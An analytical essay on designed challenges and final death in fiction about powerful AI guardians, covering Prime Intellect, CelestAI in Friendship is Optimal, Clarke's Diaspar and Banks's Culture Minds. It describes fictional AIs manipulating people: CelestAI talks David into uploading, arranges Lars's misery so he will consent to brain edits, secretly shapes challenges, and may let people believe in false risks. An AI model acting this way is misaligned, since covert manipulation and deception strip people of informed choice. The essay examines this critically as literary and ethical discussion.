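For the first few weeks there is hardly any wind. Caroline rows five thousand strokes, climbs from one end of the boat to the other to ease her cramps, and does this ten times before she lets herself sleep. Later the wind carries her, and she crosses the equator after sixty days. Then the wind dies down and the sun comes back, and the second half takes twice as long as the first. She lands on Lawrence's beach after 186 days. Nobody had tried a boat before, so there are no odds for it. Lawrence had thought her success would be surprising but far from impossible.

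### Why the Task matters more than the deaths

Neither the Task nor an exhibition can kill Caroline for good. Palmer's exhibition hurts her far more than the sun does, but it seems to matter less, mainly because her skill has so little effect on how it turns out. The importance of a danger therefore seems to depend on more than how much a person stands to suffer.

In Timothy's tunnel, Caroline reflects that she isn't meant to survive. She will die whatever she does, though her rating may depend on how well she dies. On Lawrence's planet, her swimming and her guess about the echoes, which Williams calls useless skills, help decide whether she ever reaches Lawrence.

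The rules of the Task also stay the same. In Fred's own world, by contrast, he flies after Caroline when she runs away. In the tunnel, she wonders whether Timothy is aiming the falling stalactites at her and concludes that it doesn't matter, though it would matter a great deal on the Task. Lawrence watches her the whole way and dreads her arrival. He could have Prime Intellect sink the boat with a tidal wave, but he doesn't because he offered the Task and thinks cheating would be cowardly.

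Lawrence's planet isn't much like a wilderness. He has stocked the ship with food, workshops and tools that never run down, and Caroline realises that nothing is there by accident. She gets through the Task partly by asking herself what a man of his age and temperament would do. In that sense the Task is as much a designed game as Timothy's cave, and the five Death Jockeys who flew to Lawrence treated it as one.

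Caroline takes on the Task to confront Lawrence, the man who built Prime Intellect, rather than for the puzzle. She has discovered that Prime Intellect put hundreds of inhabited worlds into storage. She can't wish for a meeting because Lawrence would have to agree to it, and he sees only people who complete the Task. The Death Jockeys faced the same sun and sea, but they didn't need anything from him when they arrived. If Caroline had failed, she would never have got to speak to him.

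The difficulty of the journey also affects how Lawrence treats her. He tells her she can stay as long as she likes, because he has made her come such a long way and feels he owes her something in return. When she asks him to teach her how Prime Intellect works, he does, although he thinks it could be dangerous. He would hardly have felt he owed her anything if she could have wished herself onto his beach.

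Even so, Caroline could have waited and tried again if the voyage had failed. The stored worlds had already been in storage for nearly six hundred years. But while she was still building the boat, Lawrence decided that if she reached him, he would hear her out and then make the planet bigger so that nobody could repeat the voyage. He might well have enlarged it if she had sunk, too.

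## Challenges composed by the AI for the person who faces them

Lawrence set one Task for everybody, and nearly everybody failed it. CelestAI, the AI in *Friendship is Optimal*, instead gives each person their own world and fills it with problems that suit them. A *designed challenge* is a difficulty that an AI composes for the person who will face it.

Prime Intellect could hardly work like this, because Lawrence forbade it to read minds. It will build any cave Timothy orders, but Timothy has to think of it first, so the Death Jockeys depend on human hosts for ideas. CelestAI has no such rule, and by the time somebody lives in Equestria, it has scanned their entire brain.

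Iceman evidently knew Williams's novel. TV Tropes cites a passage in which Hanna dreams that her AI discovers a law of physics and at once becomes all-powerful, then scolds herself for magical thinking. CelestAI takes longer to become all-powerful, and does so mostly by understanding people and thinking very fast.

### How CelestAI composes a life

CelestAI has to satisfy a person's values, meaning whatever they care about, including things that don't feel good at the time. Its goal also requires it to do this through friendship and ponies, so someone who wants to solve puzzles has to do it as a pony.

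CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values, so it has to supply difficulty to anyone who cares about overcoming it. Other goals would not require this. In the story, CelestAI destroys a machine that a depressed programmer built by accident. The machine was about to release a plague that would fix everyone's face in something like a smile. An AI that maximized smiles would have no reason to give anybody a hard problem, and one that maximized pleasure could do to everyone what AnneMarie did to herself.

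CelestAI starts learning about people while they are still human and playing Equestria Online at home. The game copies a player's speech and gestures to their pony. CelestAI plays all the other characters, improvises their replies, and sometimes steps out of the fiction to ask what the player thinks of the game. It should also adapt its manner to each person. But in a comment on *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a sequel by another FIMFiction writer, Chatoyance, someone who is evidently Iceman accepts the criticism that the CelestAI in his own story talks to everybody in much the same way.

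After the upload, CelestAI knows everything about the person's mind and builds them a *shard*, a private world whose landscape and inhabitants exist for that person's benefit. Shards needn't follow ordinary geometry, and CelestAI can run them faster or slower than the world outside. It can also improve the person's memory or remove their boredom, provided they agree.

CelestAI edits some skills into new arrivals during the upload, so they can walk on four legs and know the right gestures straight away. But it doesn't edit in magic for David, a student who becomes a unicorn named Light Sparks. He has to learn to use his horn from nothing, almost certainly because CelestAI knows he values starting from scratch. Learning to walk again would also have been a challenge, but presumably not one he valued.

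Finally, CelestAI rewards people with badges for almost everything, places on high-score boards, and a currency called bits. TV Tropes describes all of these as useless except for bragging and for steering people who like to see a number go up.

### Light Sparks and his score

David is lonely, and his first important problem in the game is a social one. A bully is bothering a shy unicorn called Butterscotch, who seems to have to either put up with him or fight back. David, whose character is still called "Unnamed Unicorn #14", suggests that she block the bully instead. The game raises David's kindness by two points, though nobody explains what the points mean, and he becomes Butterscotch's first friend.

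CelestAI later talks David into uploading by dwelling on his lack of success with women. Butterscotch, until then a character that CelestAI operated, gets a mind of her own and falls in love with him. CelestAI keeps most of her history but revises some of it, including the constant bullying. David's kindness was real, in that he didn't know anybody had arranged the scene. But CelestAI wrote both the bully and the victim, and it could remove the bullying when it no longer needed it.

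As Light Sparks, David studies how magic works, and the solution to one of his puzzles refers to the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses from the 1980s that gave players extra lives or other help in some of Konami's video games. A brilliant unicorn who had never heard of video games might be unable to solve that puzzle, or at least miss the joke. So CelestAI seems to have fitted the puzzle to David's memories as well as his intelligence.

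Light Sparks gets bits for both his breakthroughs and sex. He finds that an epiphany earned about four times as many bits as a particularly good time in bed, and he privately wonders whether it will really make him four times happier.

He is right to wonder. CelestAI needs a scale with a fixed unit and a true zero to say that one thing is four times as good as another, which is much more than knowing which of the two he prefers. It presumably needs such a scale, since it is trying to get each person as close as possible to a maximum. But what the award covers also matters. Suppose he gets 400 bits for an epiphany that took forty hours of being stuck, and 100 for an evening of three hours. That is 10 bits an hour for the epiphany and about 33 for the evening. The forty hours should count in the puzzle's favour if being stuck is part of what he values, and against it if he hated them, but an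 award for the final moment doesn't show which is true.

The bits also appear to track how satisfied Light Sparks is rather than how good he is at magic, so a plodding student who loved his work could earn as many as a genius.

### What danger there is

Nobody in *Friendship is Optimal* dies for sport as the Death Jockeys do. A Hasbro executive pitches the game as something new, an online game that isn't mainly about fighting and killing. Some players fight and kill anyway, and so do some people after they upload, because this satisfies their values. Dying means no more than a trip to the hospital, and the pain is never very bad. Caroline would therefore find Equestria tame unless CelestAI made an exception for her, which its goal would seem to require.

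People can still suffer mentally, although CelestAI tries to reduce this. Lars, a businessman who has made a fortune from the game, is miserable for his first month as a pony called Hoppy Times. He then asks CelestAI to change his brain so that he enjoys being a pony. He learns that it could have done this on the first day, but that he would have refused. He demands to know why it didn't set things up so that he would eventually agree, and CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it had. His bad month was also a designed challenge, and CelestAI had chosen how it would end before it began.

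Light Sparks can presumably get a puzzle wrong, and CelestAI's goal doesn't require everybody to win. Somebody who would despise a game they couldn't lose should get one they can lose. But CelestAI would then be choosing their defeats too, and it would choose only defeats that did them good.

Readers of *Caelum Est Conterrens* argued about a small version of this. Chatoyance gives the game a pause button, which makes a player's pony untouchable while they leave the room. One reader found this odd for an online game and remembered a friend who had left his keyboard while his character stood where an ogre kept appearing, so somebody had to keep luring it away. Another time, the friend left his character underwater and it drowned. The reader liked the sense of danger and enjoyed having to find a safe place before taking a break, so their own machine probably wouldn't have the button. CelestAI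 would likely treat most people who value danger the same way, removing the protections they notice but keeping the one that stops them from dying.

Somebody who wanted a real chance of final death would be harder to satisfy. CelestAI does sometimes let people die for good, so the request isn't out of the question. But Equestria lasts for hundreds of millions of years. For a person with a hundred million good years ahead, a one-in-a-million chance of final death costs a hundred years on average, so a single fight would have to be worth more to them than a century of everything else they enjoy. CelestAI would probably look for something cheaper, such as persuading them to want something else, as it did with Lars. (It might also be tempted to let them believe in a risk that wasn't there.)

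### Why teachers do the same thing

There is nothing sinister about fitting a problem to a person. A piano teacher doesn't start a beginner on Liszt. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1930s that teaching should aim at what a child can do with help but not yet alone. In the 1970s, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed climbers, chess players and surgeons about being completely absorbed in what they did. He found that this tended to happen when the challenge roughly matched their skill. People were anxious when a task was much too hard and bored when it was much too easy.

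Game designers also fit challenges to the player, sometimes in secret. In the horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005), enemies become easier to deal with if a player keeps dying. Many players finished the game without knowing this.

For one simple kind of learning there is even a formula. Robert Wilson, Amitai Shenhav and colleagues worked it out in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning* (2019). Imagine a learner who has to sort items into two kinds. Let Δ be an item's distance from the borderline, so that a large Δ means an easy item, and let β be the precision of the learner's judgement. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

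chance of error = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning means raising β. A small rise in β reduces the errors by an amount proportional to Δ times the height of the bell curve at βΔ. On the borderline, where Δ is zero, the learner can only guess and gains nothing from being slightly more precise. On very easy items there are hardly any errors left to remove. The gain is greatest where βΔ equals 1, and Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the best items are the ones the learner gets wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

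Magic is nothing like sorting items into two kinds, so the exact figure doesn't apply to Light Sparks. But the formula suggests that a teacher who only wanted him to improve would let him fail fairly often. It also shows that there is little wrong with learning from puzzles matched to the student. Light Sparks learns something about magic by solving a puzzle, even if his teacher chose it with great care.

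### Whether the outcome is already settled

A teacher only guesses what a pupil can do, but CelestAI has a complete model of Light Sparks's mind. If it can run that model forward, it knows before he starts whether he will solve the puzzle.

Light Sparks's effort still matters even though CelestAI forecasts that he will solve the puzzle, because the forecast depends on his working at it. If he were going to give up, the forecast would be different. The idea that a forecast makes effort pointless is a version of what ancient philosophers called the Idle Argument: if it is fated that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that calling the doctor may be fated too, as part of how you recover.

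But CelestAI uses its forecast to choose the puzzle, whereas the coach didn't choose the length of the mile. If Light Sparks were half as clever, CelestAI would have picked an easier puzzle, and he would have solved that too and been just as pleased. So his success depends on his effort but is very little evidence of his ability.

Information theory can put a number on this. If somebody gives success a probability of *p* beforehand, the average information they get from seeing the outcome is

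*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Probability of success beforehand | Average information from the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.85 | 0.61 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits |

These bits are unrelated to CelestAI's currency. CelestAI is in the bottom row and learns nothing from watching. Light Sparks is in a higher row as long as he thinks he might fail. If he works out that CelestAI would never give him a puzzle he couldn't solve, he drops to the bottom row too. He can still learn about magic by solving the puzzle, but he can no longer learn whether he was good enough.

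Computerised adaptive exams avoid this problem. A candidate gets a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Many candidates therefore get about half their answers right, whatever their ability, and the score comes from how hard the questions were. Light Sparks could measure himself in the same way if he knew how difficult his puzzles were for other people. He could compare results with his human friend James, who used to play the game with him and now, as Dark Roast, runs a coffee shop that sometimes connects to Light Sparks's shard. But CelestAI decides when the shop connects, and CelestAI also fills in the high-score boards.

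CelestAI also has a record of letting people think they are beating it when they are doing what it wants. Choosing a puzzle that somebody can solve is very different from quietly making the puzzle easier while they work on it, just as finding a child an opponent of her own strength is different from losing to her on purpose. Light Sparks cannot tell from inside his shard which of these CelestAI is doing. He could ask, since CelestAI rarely lies outright, but he would need to word the question very carefully.

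On balance, a designed challenge can still train Light Sparks and give him the pleasure of working something out, but it is a poor test of him. Not everyone will mind, since plenty of people do crosswords without wanting to know how they compare with other solvers. But it should bother anyone who wants a rank like Caroline's on the circuit, which depends on the judgement of people who weren't made for her.

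### Clarke's sagas and the Jester

In Arthur C. Clarke's earlier novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), the machine-run city of Diaspar has the opposite fault, because its artificial adventures aren't written for any particular player. Its people live for about a thousand years at a time, then return to the memory of the Central Computer, which will recreate them many thousands of years later. Only about one in a hundred is alive at any moment. The city is perfectly safe, so people seek excitement in *sagas*, adventures that they share with friends and can't distinguish from reality while they last. Artists prepared the sagas long ago and left room for players to make choices.

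The young hero, Alvin, keeps spoiling the sagas. At the start of the book, he and his friends are on an underground adventure, and he wants to climb out and see the sky. The saga has no sky, so it breaks down and they all wake up at home, which annoys his friends. Everybody else in Diaspar is terrified of the outside, and the adventures they enjoy all take place in enclosed spaces.

CelestAI would never make this mistake. It would have read Alvin's longing in his mind and put a sky at the top of the tunnel, perhaps with a badge for finding it. Alvin would have been happier that evening, and he might never have left. Because the saga disappoints him, he keeps looking for a way out of the real city and eventually finds Lys, a country of human beings that the people of Diaspar have forgotten and that nobody composed for him. A badly fitted world can accidentally give people who want to find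 something that isn't about them the real thing, while CelestAI can offer only a convincing substitute.

Diaspar's founders worried that a perfectly ordered city would stagnate, so they created the office of Jester. The Jester, Khedron, is allowed to upset things now and then with pranks, which can be mere practical jokes or attacks on something everyone believes. The founders decided how much disorder the city could bear and let the Jester choose its form. They also arranged for an occasional person like Alvin, who has no earlier lives and none of the usual fear. Khedron enjoys disorder within the limits of his office, and he helps Alvin at first. When he sees that Alvin's discoveries may change Diaspar for good, he takes fright and retreats into the computer's memory to wait for a later age.

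CelestAI might appoint a Jester by making part of a challenge depend on something it couldn't predict, as board-game designers do with dice. But dice make an outcome uncertain without making it depend on the player, so they don't help Light Sparks find out how good he is. He would do better to ask for a puzzle that CelestAI had written before it scanned him and had promised not to adjust. He might fail at it for years, and if CelestAI judged that this would satisfy his values less than a puzzle fitted to him, it would have reason to talk him out of asking.

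### Endless life in *Caelum Est Conterrens*

Increasing the difficulty as a person improves creates another problem if the person never dies. Chatoyance takes this up in *Caelum Est Conterrens* (rough Latin for "heaven is terrifying"). Its middle-aged heroine, Síofra, adores Equestria Online. She has to decide whether to emigrate there for good, whether she can understand what that would mean, and whether she can trust CelestAI's account of it.

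The novel distinguishes two ways of living forever. A *loop immortal* stays much the same, and so eventually repeats the same experiences without remembering them. A *ray immortal* keeps growing without limit into something the original person might not recognise.

There may be no comfortable third way, because a mind with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. A ten-bit mind has 1,024, so by its 1,025th step it must have repeated one. A human brain has so many states that nobody in Equestria would come near using them all in a few hundred million years, but a mind of fixed size that lives forever must eventually repeat itself. A person would probably run out of puzzles that felt new long before they ran out of states. CelestAI can put this off by giving them more memory, but then their mind grows. If a person's ability improved by only 1 per cent a year, it would be about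 21,000 times as great after a thousand years.

Either choice creates a problem for designed challenges. CelestAI could let a loop immortal repeatedly forget the Konami Code puzzle and solve it again, even a million times. Each solution would take real thinking, and each epiphany would be as good as the first, but the person would never progress, and CelestAI would need only one puzzle. A ray immortal would progress, but the puzzles that delighted Light Sparks would soon be trivial, and after long enough there might be little left of the person who once cared about starting from scratch.

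TV Tropes reports that in Iceman's story most people show no sign of boredom after hundreds of millions of years. This is weak reassurance, since people can have their boredom removed. Boredom is one way a person notices that a challenge is no longer challenging, so Light Sparks would lose a useful signal if he agreed to have his removed.

### Paradise or horror

Readers have never agreed on whether Equestria is a good place to end up. TV Tropes lists the story under "Misaimed Fandom" because some readers don't see it as cosmic horror and miss Iceman's warning. But many people who understand the warning would still upload. Writers have continued the argument in fiction. In 2021 Ponyfeather Publishing published *Badge Granted*, an anthology of fifteen stories by fifteen writers set in Iceman's world. It runs to more than 700 pages, even though it leaves out *Caelum Est Conterrens* and most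 of the other stories fans had named as most important, because they were novels.

Those who see a paradise often think about Light Sparks, who was lonely and now has love, friends and absorbing work, while those who see a horror tend to think about everything CelestAI destroyed to make room for him, including intelligent aliens. He will probably never find out about them. Readers can accept both descriptions and still disagree, mostly about whether his happiness can make up for what he doesn't know.

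A 2016 post on the blog of the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting with its own superintelligent machines, comes close to this. It calls the humans in Iceman's story absurdly lucky, given what usually happens to people who build such an AI and get it slightly wrong. But it expresses horror that CelestAI creates minds to satisfy other minds without first checking whether the values they must satisfy are sane or ethical.

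When Caroline wants somebody to kill her, she needs a host who agrees, and Palmer existed before she asked. A person in Equestria who values killing needs a victim, and CelestAI can make one. According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI gives the ponies it creates the same value as humans, so it would have to satisfy the victim too. The easiest way would be to create a victim who enjoys the hunt and doesn't mind dying, since there is a hospital afterwards. Nobody in this arrangement would have anything to complain of, but the victim's consent counts for less than Palmer's because CelestAI gave the victim those values to suit someone else.

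## People who refuse the backup so that death is final

Prime Intellect ends any experience that might cause a death it can't undo. The AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels could save nearly everybody too, but they let people refuse. The Culture is a spacefaring society with no money, no laws and no need to work. Its most powerful AIs, called Minds, run the starships and many of the larger habitats. People can keep a backup that lets them come back in a new body if they die. Some prefer to go without, and for them an accident can mean final death.

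Final death is quite normal in the Culture. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, as Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay about his invented society. They spend about three centuries in bodies that seem to be in their mid-twenties, then age and die. They see death as "giving shape to life" and think it bad manners to pretend that it is unnatural. But anyone can instead choose biological immortality, or go into storage and ask to wake up when something interesting happens.

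### The Disposables of Masaq'

Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) takes place on Masaq', a ring-shaped artificial world about three million kilometres across, run by a Mind known as Hub. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (61)*, calls the Culture's humans "thrill-seeking", a description that fits those on Masaq', who go wing-flying and ride rafts on rivers of lava.

People who take part in lethal sports without a backup call themselves Disposables. According to The Culture Wiki, a fan reference site, the name comes from a chapter about wing-flying in *Look to Windward*. About half of the people flying in that session are Disposables, including Feli Vitrouv, and they are proud of the name. In a line quoted on Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, Banks remarks on how odd it is that people happily adopt epithets they would "fight to the death to throw off" if somebody else had imposed them.

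A Disposable gives up only one of her protections. In *A back-up copy of yourself*, a forum post, a reader of the novels explains that people in the Culture carry a terminal, which keeps them in touch with the local Mind, and that the Mind can whisk them out of an emergency in an instant. So for a Disposable to die for good, her flight has to go fatally wrong and Hub has to fail to catch her. If one flight in a thousand goes wrong, and Hub misses one emergency in a thousand, her chance of final death is one in a million per flight. (These figures are invented.)

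She can also make herself harder to rescue. At a party early in the novel, a young man called Olsule tries to call Hub on what turns out to be a brooch. Hub notices his trouble anyway and speaks to him through another guest's nose ring and then through a serving tray. It tells him that he left all his terminals at home, and when he demands to know why it didn't warn him, it replies that he had asked it not to. Prime Intellect treats people under a Death Contract much as Hub treats Olsule, except that Hub will change the instruction if Olsule changes his mind.

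According to The Culture Wiki's *Masaq' orbital*, an unusually large share of people on Masaq' keep backups because the local star could flare and kill people on the surface, though the sports are the supposed reason. A Disposable who gives up her backup to make her flying matter also gives up her protection against a flare, and this extra risk adds nothing to the flying.

### What Hub makes of them

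Hub has better reason than most guardians to hate all this. In a war eight hundred years earlier, when it was the Mind of a warship, it had to destroy three worlds like Masaq', killing several thousand people. It watched them die in extreme slow motion, because it has billions of thoughts a second while a human has twenty or thirty. It tells Ziller, an alien composer living on Masaq', that it means to spend the rest of its existence protecting the "fragile little bodies" in its care, because it knows how easy they are to destroy.

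Yet it doesn't stop anybody from climbing a mountain. When Ziller asks why he should go on composing if a Mind can write music like his, Hub tells him to think like a mountaineer. Some people sweat for days and risk injury, or in some cases permanent death, to climb a summit they could have flown to, and find others who did fly there having a picnic. "It is the struggle that they crave," Hub says, and it thinks the picnickers should share their food. Banks was evidently fond of such climbers. In a line quoted on Quotewise, he lists romance, studying dead languages and climbing high mountains without a safety harness among the things that "really mattered in life".

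Hub's explanation is a good defence of climbing, but it doesn't explain why anyone would climb without a backup. A climber with a backup works just as hard and can fall just as far, so someone who only wants the struggle loses nothing by having one.

Feli Vitrouv and her friends must want something more, and my best guess is that they want a fear that makes sense. A character in the novel decides he isn't ashamed of being afraid, because fear has a purpose. He adds that sophisticated people rely on it less, since they have other ways of coping if things go badly. A backup is one such way. A flyer who has one may still feel her stomach lurch when she jumps, but she knows she can ignore it, while a Disposable has to take it seriously.

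### Gurgeh and the shortage of threats

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of Banks's earlier novel *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's best game-players, and he is bored. Early in the book, a drone he knows (a small robot with a mind of its own) tells him that he enjoys his life in the Culture but that it can't threaten him enough, because a true gambler needs the chance of losing, or even of ruin, to feel fully alive.

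A drone called Mawhrin-Skel helps Gurgeh cheat at a game in the hope of a perfect win, then uses the evidence to blackmail him. The threat works because his great reputation is about the only thing anyone could take away from him. The Culture has no courts, but Banks says that when somebody behaves badly, other people stop talking to them, leave them out of parties and write sarcastic articles about them. Gurgeh agrees to go on a mission for Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, in which Minds make most of the important decisions, has been watching him.

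Contact sends Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, where a complicated game decides people's careers and the winner becomes emperor. In one match, Gurgeh and his opponent, a judge, each agree to be mutilated if they lose. Gurgeh risks less, since people from the Culture can recover fully from wounds that would maim anybody else. Near the end the emperor tries to kill him, and the drone that has travelled with him saves his life.

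Gurgeh faces threats, and he plays better than he ever has. But he has much less choice than a Disposable, who knows what she is refusing and why. He goes because somebody is blackmailing him, and he learns only afterwards that Special Circumstances was using him to bring down the empire. The drone that saved him was Mawhrin-Skel in disguise.

Banks doesn't seem to have thought that people in general needed this treatment. In his essay, he accepts that a life of pure enjoyment would feel slightly empty, but his remedy is for people to feel useful, which most of them do indirectly by taking pride in Contact's good works. He thinks a contented society should provide freedom from mortal fear. He answered "No" in 2012 when the magazine *New Humanist* asked him whether the messy struggle, with its scarcity and crime, was what made life worthwhile.

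### How long a Disposable lasts

Suppose a Disposable flies once a week, and each flight has a chance *q* of killing her for good. Her chance of surviving *n* flights is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a million, she will last 1/*q* flights on average, which is a million flights, or about 19,000 years. The median is lower, at about 13,000 years. Half of all such flyers will have died when (1 − *q*)ⁿ reaches one half, at an *n* of about 0.693/*q*, or 693,000 flights. The average is higher because a few flyers survive for an extremely long time.

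| Years of weekly flights | Chance of being alive if *q* is one in a million | Chance of being alive if *q* is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 300 | 98.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 13,000 | 51% | Practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | Practically none |

(The table leaves out every other cause of death.)

The row for 300 years is the most relevant to most people in the Culture. If the risk of death is one in a million per flight, a woman who flies every week of her long youth will almost certainly die of old age, but if it is one in 10,000, nearly four out of five such women will die flying.

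The average loss from a single flight also depends on how many years she has left. If she has 300, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens her life by an average of a little over two and a half hours, which may be no longer than she spends in the air. In CelestAI's Equestria, the same risk would shorten a life by an average of a century, so Disposables look much more sensible in a society where people expect to die anyway.

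An immortal who keeps flying at a constant risk *q* will almost certainly die in a flight eventually, however small *q* is. After a million years of weekly flights, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, her chance of still being alive is less than one in a billion billion.

She could escape this by making her flights safer quickly enough. Her risk in the first century is about 0.52 per cent. If she then halves the danger of each flight every century, her total risk is 0.52 + 0.26 + 0.13 and so on, which never exceeds 1.04 per cent. She could fly every week for ever and have about a 99 per cent chance of never dying of it. After a thousand years, though, each flight would be about a thousand times safer than her first, so refusing a backup would make little difference to the risk she takes.

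Even if the danger keeps shrinking, it may not shrink fast enough for her to live for ever. Suppose it falls to half its original level in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so she will eventually die of it. She would need more than 10⁵⁷ centuries to reach an even chance of having died, and Banks points out that even universes die. But an immortal still can't have a fixed danger that is worth fearing and also a good chance of living for ever.

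### Whether a guardian should allow it

The Culture interferes with people mainly to protect others. It assigns a murderer a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again, but it doesn't assign slap-drones to wing-flyers. Mill drew roughly the same line in *On Liberty*, and *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a commentator who calls the Culture a "liberal Utopia".

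Doctors work under a similar rule. In England, a competent adult can refuse treatment even if they will die without it. In *Re T* (1992), the judge Lord Donaldson said that the patient's reasons could be rational, irrational, unknown or non-existent. The rule seems even more important when the guardian is a Mind. A patient who dislikes one doctor can find another, but someone Hub had decided to keep alive would have nowhere to go on Masaq'. Hub also can't offer a Disposable a substitute, because she wants a flight on which her own skill keeps her alive, and making it safe would ruin that.

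Banks describes a more painful case in *The State of the Art* (1989), a novella about a Culture ship that visits Earth in the 1970s. One of its agents, Dervley Linter, decides to stay. He has nearly all his Culture improvements removed, and says he feels alive for a change and that the risk is the whole point. Then muggers stab him in the street. His friend Diziet Sma could easily get him back to the ship, but he raises a hand, apparently to stop her, and dies.

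A Disposable refuses a backup in advance, while she is calm and unhurt. Linter has to make his choice again after he has been stabbed, and he still refuses help that is close by. His refusal then is better evidence of what he wants than anything he said when he was healthy, although being stabbed probably made it harder for him to think carefully.

Sma has little patience with the philosophy behind this. She thinks people in the Culture who worry that they don't suffer enough are inventing a problem and should be glad of the lives they have, and she has a point. A character in *Look to Windward* argues that a heaven in which nothing could change for the worse would just be death. Even if that is right, life can still get worse for somebody with a backup. When Ziller complains at a party that the Culture's people scarcely seem able to suffer, one guest protests that a certain Lemil Kimp broke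 his heart, which is a kind of suffering a backup doesn't prevent.

People who keep a backup can still have something real at stake, but only those who refuse one can risk a final death, and it is an open question whether having that stake is worth a life.

In Banks's novel, Kabe, an ambassador from a species called the Homomda, wonders how seriously people in the Culture have thought about refusing a backup. He recalls that a few celebrities once announced that they would live once and die for ever, and billions of people copied them. When opinion-formers later took up backups, billions copied them too. Kabe's own people would call this mad and childish, though he isn't so sure.

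If refusing backups is a fashion, people who die while it lasts can't change their minds when it ends. Suppose a billion people give up their backups for twenty years and go wing-flying every week, with a one-in-a-million chance of dying each time. About a million of them will die for good, and many of those would have gone back to backups when everyone else did.

The court in *Re T* had a similar worry. T was a pregnant woman in hospital after a car crash, and she refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court let the doctors give her blood anyway, partly because it thought her mother's influence had overborne her own judgement. She could have refused for a bad reason, as long as the decision was her own. Fashion is a much weaker pressure than a mother at the bedside, and a Mind that overruled everyone who copied a celebrity would overrule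 people constantly. But it could ask each Disposable every year whether she still refuses a backup, preferably away from her friends.

Final death is also hard on the people left behind, and perhaps harder where most of the dead can come back. In *Look to Windward*, Quilan, a soldier of the same species as Ziller, has lost his wife in a civil war. Their people normally carry a device called a Soulkeeper that preserves the mind at death, but nobody could recover hers. His grief leads him to accept a mission to kill billions of people on Masaq'.

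Few widowers would go as far as Quilan did, and his wife hadn't refused anything. Anyone who loved a Disposable would have a further reason for bitterness, because she could have come back but had arranged not to. That seems a good reason for her to talk to them, and listen, before she gives up her backup. It doesn't seem a good enough reason to give them a veto, which they could use against anything dangerous she ever wanted to do.

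She might also have changed her mind. A custodian tells Quilan that life will seem worthwhile again one day. He replies that he doesn't want to feel better, because then he would no longer be the one who loved his wife. So predicting that somebody will think differently later doesn't settle which of their wishes should count. But it does give a young flyer a reason to keep a backup for twenty years, a small part of the four hundred she expects to live. She can still delete it then, whereas she can't make one after a fatal crash.

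Some people would say that she has nothing to wait for, because a backup doesn't save anybody. One character in the novel, whose body is mostly regrown, sometimes wakes up wondering whether he is still himself. If the person who comes back is only an excellent copy, then the flyer who crashed has died for good even with a backup. The backup would mainly be a comfort to her family, and the case against refusing it would depend almost entirely on them.

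Hub seems right to let an adult refuse a backup if she has thought about it for some time and still wants to. If her chance of dying is one in a million, forcing a backup on her would take away a great deal of her freedom to prevent a permanent death that will probably never happen. If the chance is one in 10,000, Hub should argue with her much harder.

Hub could also offer to keep a copy of her and use it only if the star flared. That would protect her from a danger she never wanted and leave flying as dangerous as before. But if she died in a crash, Hub would have to leave her dead even though it could bring her back and her family was begging it to. If she suspected that Hub would give in, she could no longer be sure that dying in a crash would be final.

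## Danger that only seems final

A Disposable on Masaq' can ask for a final death, but Prime Intellect restores everyone, including Caroline, whether they like it or not. To make her own death final, she has to end guaranteed restoration for all fourteen trillion people in the simulated world. In the seventh chapter of Williams's novel, she does this by arguing for about five minutes.

### How Caroline breaks the machine

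While teaching Caroline how Prime Intellect works, Lawrence has it display the Action Potential for reversing the Change. If this number falls below 1, the machine must act. The number was 37 earlier, dropped suddenly to about 12 when Caroline drove AnneMarie insane, and has since sunk to 4.6. It keeps sinking partly because people turn themselves into ever stranger things, which makes the aliens in storage, from four hundred worlds, look more human by comparison.

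Caroline speaks to Prime Intellect directly, though her contract stops it from answering, and watches the number on Lawrence's old television.

| What Caroline or Lawrence says | Action Potential | Harm of leaving the Change in place, if reversing it does 100 |
|---|---|---|
| (Before she starts) | 4.6 | 22 |
| She hasn't been human since the Change, because a human needs something to fight, resist or work for | 3.8 | 26 |
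| Some people might become human again if it were reversed, though not those like AnneMarie | 3.2 | 31 |
| The longer it lasts, the more people will end up like AnneMarie, and Prime Intellect will have to help them do it | 2.8 | 36 |
| Eventually everybody will | 1.4 | 71 |
| So the Change will cause far more death than it prevents | 1.12 | 89 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 | 99.8 |
| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 | 100.1 |

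The last column isn't in the novel. It holds the harm of reversing the Change at 100 and divides by the Action Potential.

Caroline opens with the claim she seems to care about most, that people with nothing to resist aren't human, but it only raises the harm from 22 to 26. The claim that everybody will end up like AnneMarie doubles the harm, so her case depends mostly on that claim.

Little depends on the first claim, and she is a poor example of it. She has just spent nine months struggling with a sun and an ocean to reach a man she wanted to shout at. She has also hardly ever stopped wanting things and asking for them, which Lawrence thinks is how Prime Intellect decides who is human.

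Caroline's only reason for thinking that everybody will succumb to AnneMarie's condition is that it is like a black hole, which explains only why nobody comes back. If people keep entering the condition at a steady rate, it will eventually take nearly all of them. For example, if it had taken a tenth of the population in the first 590 years (the novel gives no figure), it would have taken half after about 3,900 years and 99 per cent after about 26,000. But the rate may not be steady, because the people most tempted probably go first, and someone who has turned down perfect pleasure for six centuries may not want it.

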